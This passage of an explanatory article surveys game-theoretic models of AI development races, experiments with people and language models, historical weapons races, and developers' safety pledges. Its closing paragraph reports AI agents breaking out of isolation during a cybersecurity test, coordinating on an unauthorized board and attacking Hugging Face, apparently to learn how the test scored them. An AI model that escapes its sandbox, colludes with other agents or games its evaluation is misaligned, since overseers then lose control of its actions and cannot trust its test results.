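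When teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams has two opposing effects on the risk. Each team faces more rivals, so it takes fewer precautions at any given capability. But only fairly weak teams take risks when μ is large, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. If capabilities are public, the same change raises it from 10% to 22%.

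This is a weak argument for encouraging more developers, because extra teams increase the risk when it is already high. At that level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when μ exceeds about 3.8, where the risk is already below roughly 5%.

### Luck and the single winner

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so that a higher score improves a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The size of the improvement depends on a number they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a team that scores 0.1 more than its rival wins about 65% of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, their public-information results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

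Luck usually makes the race safer, since cutting corners improves a team's chances less. It also changes the finding about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that teams who know nothing are always at least as safe as teams who know only their own capabilities, so that part of the finding still holds. But public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge when decisiveness falls below 6. Close rivals then have less reason to undercut each other on safety, while a leader who is far ahead can still be careful.

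It is hard to judge which case fits AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for a method that works and high when they are improving one they understand. By that standard, a race to make current language models larger is more decisive than a race to find an entirely new design.

A second simplification is that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a team that is behind could cause one during testing, or release a dangerous system after losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's precautions affect the risk. If both teams' precautions count equally and luck plays no part, their formula for teams that know nothing gives a risk of 62.5% in the two-team example, up from 25%. Each team takes less care because it gets only part of the benefit.

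Several developers might also share the gains, as companies in most industries do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that a promise to give away part of the prize affects the teams' choices in the same way as lower enmity, so the formulas still apply with a smaller *e*. The warning about extra teams is less certain when many developers finish and any of them could cause a catastrophe for all. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two rivals can then be more reckless than a larger group.

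### Safety that only slows a team down

In the model, any increase in safety slows a team down, but some real precautions also make a product better. Suppose that safety levels up to 0.5 didn't slow a team at all. In the five-team race where nobody knows any capabilities, enmity is 1 and μ is 1.5, each team would then choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.3, since going lower would gain it no speed. The risk would fall from 70% to 50%. The two-team race would not change, because those teams already chose 0.75 and the precautions between 0.5 and 0.75 would slow them as much as before. Useful safety features therefore set a minimum safety level, but they don't remove the pressure to skip measures that slow a team down.

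Reducing how much all precautions slow a team down has a stronger effect. Halving the slowdown has the same effect as doubling μ, which cuts the risk in the two-team race from 25% to zero and in the five-team race from 70% to 40%. In this model, reducing the slowdown can never raise the risk, because a team's capability is fixed and it has no budget to move from safety to speed. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a later model in which companies learn to make their systems safer but the systems they release may stay just as risky. Whether automated safety research makes racing less dangerous therefore depends on what developers do with the time and money it saves them.

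### Mistakes about the danger

The model assumes that the teams know exactly how much risk each level of safety carries, which no AI developer does. The result is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose that neither team in the example knows who is ahead, and both underestimate the chance of disaster by a fifth, treating a real risk of 50% as 40%. Their equilibrium safety then falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the true risk doubles from 25% to 50%. If they think the danger is half its real size, they take no precautions, and disaster is certain. If they overestimate it by a fifth, the risk falls from 25% to about 8%.

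The model also assumes that complete safety is possible. If even the best precautions left a 20% chance of disaster, the teams would still choose a safety level of 0.75, because the extra danger would be the same whichever team won. The total risk would rise to 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%. Lower enmity and fewer teams would still reduce the risk in all these cases, but the percentages depend too heavily on the model's assumptions to use as forecasts.

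### A careful team against a careless one

All the teams in the model have the same enmity. If their enmities differed and their capabilities were public, the leader's own enmity would make no difference to its safety, because Δ/*e* depends on the second team's decision. A leader 0.4 points ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1 could choose a safety level of only 0.4, even if the leader didn't mind who won. If it were more careful, the rival would overtake it by taking no precautions. Against a rival with an enmity of 0.5, the same leader could choose 0.8.

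The teams may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a state very concerned about avoiding one takes fewer precautions when its rival is less concerned than when its rival is equally concerned. This strengthens the claim that careless developers put pressure on careful ones. A developer's concern for safety reduces the danger much less if its closest rival does not share it.

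### No regulator

Nobody in the model can enforce a rule or a promise. If someone could make every team choose complete safety, the risk would be zero and the most capable team would still win. In the two-team example, each team's expected payoff, calculated before it learns its capability, would rise from 0.375 to 0.5, so both would have a reason to accept the rule. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements of this kind as a way out of the equilibrium.

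A rule that binds only the leader can raise or lower the risk. Suppose again that capabilities are public and enmity is 1. A leader 0.6 points ahead would choose a safety level of 0.6 if left alone, for a 40% risk. If a rule forced only this leader to be completely safe, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and the risk would be about 60%. But if the leader was only 0.3 points ahead, the same rule would lower the risk from 70% to about 30%, because the second team could overtake without cutting much safety. In this model, the common fear that restraint by one country or company lets someone more dangerous win is therefore right only when the lead is large enough.

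### One choice, made once

In the model, every team chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others choose. A real developer can add precautions after a frightening test result, drop them when a rival releases a better system, or stop altogether. Some team always builds the AI in the model, so there is no way to represent Yudkowsky's later view that a project should refuse to go ahead until it knows its system is safe.

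The assumption that teams choose only once matters most for the finding about information. Under it, a leader who learns that a rival is close can respond only by planning to be less safe. If teams can watch each other and react, one can slow down, see whether the other follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop for good, and find that it is easier for both to stop if each can see immediately when the other has. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a race in which the same two firms could settle into either racing or slowing down together. Knowing a rival's capability can still be dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found, but being able to check its behaviour may make restraint possible.

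## Later models and experiments

Since 2013, economists and political scientists have built race models in which developers can also wait, watch their rivals or keep learning about safety as they advance. Some of these additions reverse the earlier results.

### When catching up makes a race safer

In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, a smaller gap between the two best teams never makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reached a more complicated answer in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) by letting competitors wait. In their model, two states compete to use a dangerous technology first. Each state's knowledge grows partly by chance, so the one behind can catch up. In every period, a state either waits to learn more or builds the technology with what it knows. If it builds, it can choose a powerful version it understands poorly or a weaker, safer one. The powerful version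 gives the state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

If the state behind is only moderately hostile, or too weak to win even by cutting corners, it waits. The danger rises if it catches up, because it then has a reason to use the risky technology. A very hostile state that is only slightly behind will gamble on a dangerous version because it can't win any other way, so the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the competitors to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level have little reason to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may take a shortcut. Export controls that hold back a rival's chip industry could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how far behind they leave the rival.

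Safety research can also backfire in this model. Suppose a powerful version carries a 50% risk of disaster and neither state would use it. If research cuts that risk to 20%, one of them may decide to go ahead, and the actual risk of disaster rises from zero to 20%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem when enmity is high, because very hostile states need less encouragement to use the dangerous version. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always help.

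### A disaster that strikes winner and loser alike

It seems natural that a bad enough disaster would frighten developers into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that he first circulated in December 2025, argues that it would not if the disaster strikes everyone. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that advanced AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it. Success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a disaster costs each of them 300. A developer that goes first can expect

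0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −100,

while one that lets its rival go first can expect

0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 300 = −150.

Going first is better by 50, although both results are terrible. If the loss from the disaster is 3,000 instead, the results are −1,450 and −1,500, and going first is still better by 50. The loss from the disaster appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which developers go ahead despite an expected loss. In the example, racing brings a loss whenever the prize is smaller than the damage from the disaster. A larger disaster therefore puts more races in this region without stopping any of them. Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters too small to end civilization, would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. Even if a warning shot raised the estimated risk from 50% to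 90%, going first would still be better by 10. However, a warning shot might persuade a government to step in, which the example leaves out.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead anyway. If both developers wait, each gets zero, which is better than the −100 from going first. Neither then has a reason to break the truce if it trusts the other to keep it. Tan contrasts his paper with one from 2025 by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable when the risk outweighs the advantage of going first. He says they describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way.

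The disaster also cancels out of the decision only if both developers' systems are equally dangerous. Suppose one developer's system has a 50% risk of disaster and its rival's has 40%. Going first gains the more dangerous developer 50 but raises the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, so it should hold back if its loss from a disaster would exceed 500. A developer that knows its rival is more careful can therefore have reason to hold back when the shared disaster would be large enough, but in practice each may believe that it is the more careful one.

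Tan proposes two ways of closing the suicide region. The winner could share enough of the prize to make second place acceptable, or the law could make a developer liable for the harm it causes. In his two-player model, the liability has to equal the total harm to both players, which is twice the harm to one. Nobody could collect after an extinction, but Tan argues that the threat of liability would still deter developers beforehand, because they can't know whether a failure will be total or just very expensive. The argument is weaker for a developer that expects any failure to be total, or expects that a smaller one would bankrupt it before it paid in full.

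### Slowing down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change how fast they advance at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. The firms face no danger while both stay at or below it. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits, and this risk usually grows as that firm moves further above it.

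When both firms race, their profits grow quickly but the danger mounts. They can avoid the danger by both keeping level with the threshold, but their profits then grow more slowly. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant, profits grow by 10% a year when both race, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 5% a year. Avoiding the hazard therefore lowers growth by five percentage points, so keeping pace is worth more to both firms than racing if the hazard exceeds 5% a year.

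Both may still race, because each expects the other to. The model has three cases:

- With a low hazard, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- With an intermediate hazard, the firms can settle into either racing or pacing.
- With a high hazard, pacing is an equilibrium and racing all the time is not.

In this model, unlike Tan's, greater danger can therefore lead firms to hold back. A firm that stops can expect a leading rival to slow down for its own protection, and can start again if the rival does not. Neither is possible when a single launch decides the outcome. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing, but a race is still possible even when safety research is almost as fast as AI development.

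Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind runs at full speed until it catches up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold. A lagging firm that runs at full speed has therefore not necessarily rejected restraint.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until release. If safety advances at half of top speed and release is delayed by three months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth six weeks of full-speed work before its rival can react. With a delay of a year, it gains six months. In the 2013 model, ignorance of a rival's capability could make teams safer, but teams in that model could not respond to what they learned.

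### More firms with the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

A simpler example shows the reason. Suppose that *n* equal firms each spend a share *x* of their budget on speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed, and its AI is safe with probability 1 − *x*. If each firm cares only about winning safely, the equilibrium is

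*x* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1).

Each firm spends a third of its money on speed when there are two firms, and 47% when there are ten. As in the 2013 model, a firm that will probably lose anyway has less reason to pay for safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, much as in Tan's suicide region. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at this critical size. Mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances, so the model does not support a single policy for every market.

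### Three labs in Gan's model

These models mostly show whether a change makes a race safer or more dangerous. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) put numbers on a race between three AI companies, or labs. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, a span Gan calls the takeoff period.

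Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable and keeps that share throughout. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest. The total supply of compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and AI makes research ten times as productive by the end. Cutting the capability share from 50% to 25% delays the finish from 18 months to only 22, partly because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the hardest stages.

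The hazard combines a state risk, from having a powerful system in use, with a step risk, from each move to a more powerful one. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later stage by 0.36. Delay therefore allows more learning but also means more months of exposure. If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*),

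so an *H* of 1.39 gives 75%.

Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month race from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them himself. He also assumed that racing labs would put half of their compute into research, and adjusted the strength of the competition between them until the labs in his model chose that share. The model therefore shows how the two figures would change under other rules if they were right to begin with, but it provides no evidence that they are right.

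### Why the labs race

A lab that finishes a month earlier receives its money sooner, which is worth 0.25% of its expected payoff. It also has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's value. In the fitted contest, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning instead of a one-third chance. A one-month lead adds about 2.5% to the lab's expected payoff, bringing the total benefit to about 2.75%.

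Against this, the lab weighs the extra hazard. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the prospects of all three, but each counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if the same delay by every lab would reduce *H* by at least

3 × 0.0275 ≈ 0.083.

A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would include the whole loss. It would leave out the contest between labs, since one of them wins the prize whatever the speed. Under this rule, a month's delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.0025, about 33 times smaller.

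The table shows the results. The time in the third row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% (assumed) | 18 months (input) | 75% (input) |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, but each counts all the harm from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
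| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan compares the risk under racing with the risk under the common rule. The contest and the ignored harm multiply each other, so each one's share of the gap depends on which he removes first. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if he does it first, but only 39% if he removes the ignored harm first, for an average of 65%.

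The 6% figure depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the supply of compute grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months, even though the labs have almost stopped using it for capability research. The second is that safety knowledge grows at a steady rate over the same period, enough to cut the hazard at any given level of capability almost 400-fold. If safety researchers ran out of useful work after a year or two, as Bostrom's account of diminishing returns suggests they might, a delay of more than four years would achieve much less. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output.

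### A lower risk, and where the fit fails

Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, to 3.8%, instead of by 69 points. Removing the contest closes 69% of this 21-point gap if it is done first, and 44% on average over both orders. The result still supports a common rule, but the contest is no longer the main reason for the difference.

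For some inputs, no contest of any strength makes labs settle on a 50% research share. This happens when:

- the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months;
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%;
- a 12-month pause for safety work would leave the risk above about 49%, from a starting point of 75%; or
- more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having powerful systems in use.

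The labs may still race when the fit fails. A short takeoff period concentrates the danger in fewer months, which makes hurrying through it more attractive. If Gan keeps the original strength of the contest and shortens the period to nine or 12 months, the labs spend the maximum 95% on research and the risk is 77% or 79%. When the chance of catastrophe is very low, impatience and the harm the labs ignore are enough to push their research spending past 50% without any contest.

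These limits matter because they cover plausible cases. Gan cites forecasts with median takeoff periods of nine to 18 months, and surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. He argues that the risk in his model should be higher than in the surveys because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. Even so, someone who accepts the survey figures can't use the fitted model to explain a race at 50%.

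### One careful lab, more safety work or full openness

If one lab alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If the prize were smaller relative to what each lab keeps anyway, however, a slight slowdown by one lab would make the others speed up. The lab that slowed down could also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise to slow down would not last in this model.

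Requiring more safety work has a weakness similar to the one Stafford and colleagues found. If every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety, the race becomes less dangerous, and the labs respond by raising their research share to the new maximum of 75%. The risk falls to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. Gan therefore concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, would not slow the race.

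Full openness works as well as the common rule. If every lab publishes its findings on capability immediately, all three advance together and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. The ignored harm also disappears, because a lab that does more research brings everyone's finishing date forward by a third as much as if all three had done so, and raises the shared hazard by a third as much too. Each lab therefore weighs speed against hazard as a common rule would, and the labs slow to the coordinated pace.

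Openness in practice would fall short of this. If labs published late or kept some work private, part of the contest would return. The findings would also reach foreign rivals and people who wanted to misuse them. The model leaves out both groups, the second because its catastrophe comes from AI escaping its developers' control. *The IAEA Solution*, another paper by Stafford and Trager, describes a more selective bargain, in which a leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology.

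### People in a two-player race

All these results assume that developers calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved when each played a company racing against one other company. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338 people in 172 pairs.

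In each round, both players chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the players were level, each got 50.

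The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. The next table gives the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, the average length under the rules.

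| Own choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a player facing an Unsafe rival earns slightly more by always playing Unsafe than by always playing Safe. If the rival always plays Safe, a player in the 90% group can win the race by playing Unsafe just once, with only a 10% chance of a setback and an expected 99 points. These payoffs may help explain why a much higher maximum risk did not make people more careful.

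Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither held. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and the 90% groups. Their willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is hard to interpret because 69% of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

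The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. After both players had chosen Safe in a round, each step by which a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out the player's first move. After choosing Unsafe, however, players tended to be more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore weak.

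The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. In a simpler version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. Even this is a correlation, since each move depends on everything both players did before.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models in August 2026. Each model supplied 60 players, who competed against copies of the same model. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, 56% for humans, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

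GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average but played differently from people. An algorithm that grouped similar races found eleven patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of these patterns, and every race by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players.

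Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, as the idea about falling behind would suggest. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, leaders chose Unsafe 63% of the time and last-place companies chose it 50% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position, even without such a description.

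It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. In some versions of the game, replacing the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q changed the model's choices. A model may therefore be responding to the word "Unsafe" instead of weighing the risk. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and do not treat the models as substitutes for people.

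### What small stakes can show about companies

The human players could earn a bonus of up to £5 for about 20 minutes' work, and they could not talk to each other. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas in Tan's and Gan's models a catastrophe ruins everyone. An AI company has far more to gain and lose, and its decisions involve executives, engineers, investors and lawyers. The share of Unsafe choices in the game therefore can't be used to estimate how often a company would cut corners.

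The game is more informative about assumptions that the models share. People did not act as if they had chosen one level of safety at the start, which is what teams do in the 2013 model and labs do in Gan's. They tended to follow their rival's last move, which fits better with Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each side shows restraint only while it sees the other doing the same. Following a rival in this way could spread caution as well as recklessness.

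Researchers can also use small games to compare rules cheaply. They could randomly assign some pairs to see each other's moves at once and others to see them three rounds late, which would test the prediction that hidden progress makes restraint harder. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest similar experiments with monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns. Researchers would still need to check the results against what companies do, but if a rule failed with £2 at stake, its supporters would need a good explanation of why it should work with billions.

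## Whether real developers race as the models predict

Governments and companies have made similar choices with far more than £2 at stake. In two twentieth-century weapons programmes, one side kept going after its supposed rival had stopped. AI companies have a shorter record, but in 2026 two of the leading ones slowed parts of their work without any agreement that their competitors would do the same.

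### The American atomic bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission eight months before. But in mid-1942 German physicists told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that they could not expect to finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and he left them with a small research programme. The Americans did not know this, and they spent most of the Manhattan Project's budget after Germany had in effect stopped trying to build a bomb.

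In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The mission confirmed this in the spring of 1945, when it captured the German reactor experiment and the people who ran it. The American project still sped up. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to save time than in the period after Germany surrendered.

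The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up their own bomb project. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled asking his colleagues why they were staying. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

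In the 2013 model, a team with no rival has no reason to hurry. The Americans did have another reason, the war with Japan. But they had started the project because of the German threat, and the pace hardly changed when that threat disappeared. A mistaken belief about a rival can start a race, and by the time someone corrects it, thousands of people may have other reasons to finish.

### Soviet biological weapons

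The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union, Britain and other countries in signing a convention that bans their development, production and stockpiling. Joy cited this treaty as a precedent for relinquishing dangerous technologies. The treaty had no inspectors, however, and soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which claimed to make civilian medicines while it worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people.

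Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found nothing in use. The Soviet scientists had therefore spent nearly two decades trying to keep up with a programme that no longer existed.

Western governments did have some warning. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not disprove this for more than a decade. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

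In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain the longer a cheat can hide its progress. The Soviet case supports this, but it also shows that cheating does not always restart a race. The United States did not resume making biological weapons when it learned of the Soviet programme, probably because its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. A government that believed a rival was secretly close to superintelligence might feel less secure.

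In 2022, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl drew on such history in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"*. They warned that earlier claims had often been wrong and that acting on such claims can create the race people feared. Still, rivals are not always idle. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, helped by secrets its spies had taken from the Manhattan Project.

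### The case for a careful developer at the front

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 on the theory that a careful company could make the AI race safer by joining it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explains the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so one company could not prevent it by staying out, and that the size of the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. A company at the front can publish safety methods for others to copy and make responsible practices a competitive advantage. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

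Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and denies that it means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He gave a further reason in TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic*, saying that identifying the dangers is an empirical matter that requires building and studying powerful systems.

Amodei also concedes a drawback in the theory, which is that a leading company can pull others further towards good practices but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives this drawback more weight. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that a company racing towards superintelligence induces others to race too, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei accepts that a company can still set an example from second place, which Mowshowitz takes as a further reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to lead.

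The 2013 model partly supports Mowshowitz. When capabilities are public, a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead and on how badly the second team wants to win, so the leader's good intentions alone change nothing. A careful leader has to get far ahead or change its rivals' behaviour. There is some evidence that Anthropic has changed its rivals' behaviour. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies similar to Anthropic's after Anthropic released its own. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

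Anthropic's earliest attempt at restraint went less well. It finished training its first chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race. He later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months into that period, and the race began. TIME judged that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

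Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had spread inside OpenAI before OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one within weeks. If those rumours influenced the decision, OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic's chatbot without knowing that Anthropic had delayed its release. Anthropic had not announced the delay, so the delay could hardly have encouraged OpenAI to wait.

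### Promises to stand aside or pause

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

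In the terms of the race models, this promise sets OpenAI's enmity towards a safe rival to zero, which would remove much of the pressure on both. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough. Two years is also far longer than recent leads, so several projects could meet the condition at the same time, including OpenAI's own. The company has not publicly invoked the promise. On 30 November 2026, it wrote that it believes in competition in which many companies can succeed, but did not mention standing aside for one of them.

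Developers later tied their promises of restraint to their own test results. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form: if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, delaying the model if necessary until they are ready. People can agree to such a rule without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. If a developer kept to the rule whatever its rivals did, its behavior would contradict the race models, in which rivals largely determine how careful a team can be.

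In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to launch models too, and Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests, and after almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says he found even this short delay painful. Because the tests came out well, it is unknown whether the company would have accepted a delay of months.

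In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the most demanding part of its promise, which was to pause training powerful models if their abilities surpassed its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

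The argument for such exits is that a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind technically and commercially and achieves little of the safety it wanted. Fudan University summarizes this reasoning in an account of a proposal for laboratories in several countries to pause together. The argument closely matches the rule Armstrong and colleagues derived, that a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The plans companies wrote in advance therefore largely fit the models. But within six months of Anthropic's change, both companies had stopped some of their most advanced training without waiting for anyone else.

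### The slowdowns of 2026

The first of these pauses came after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them.

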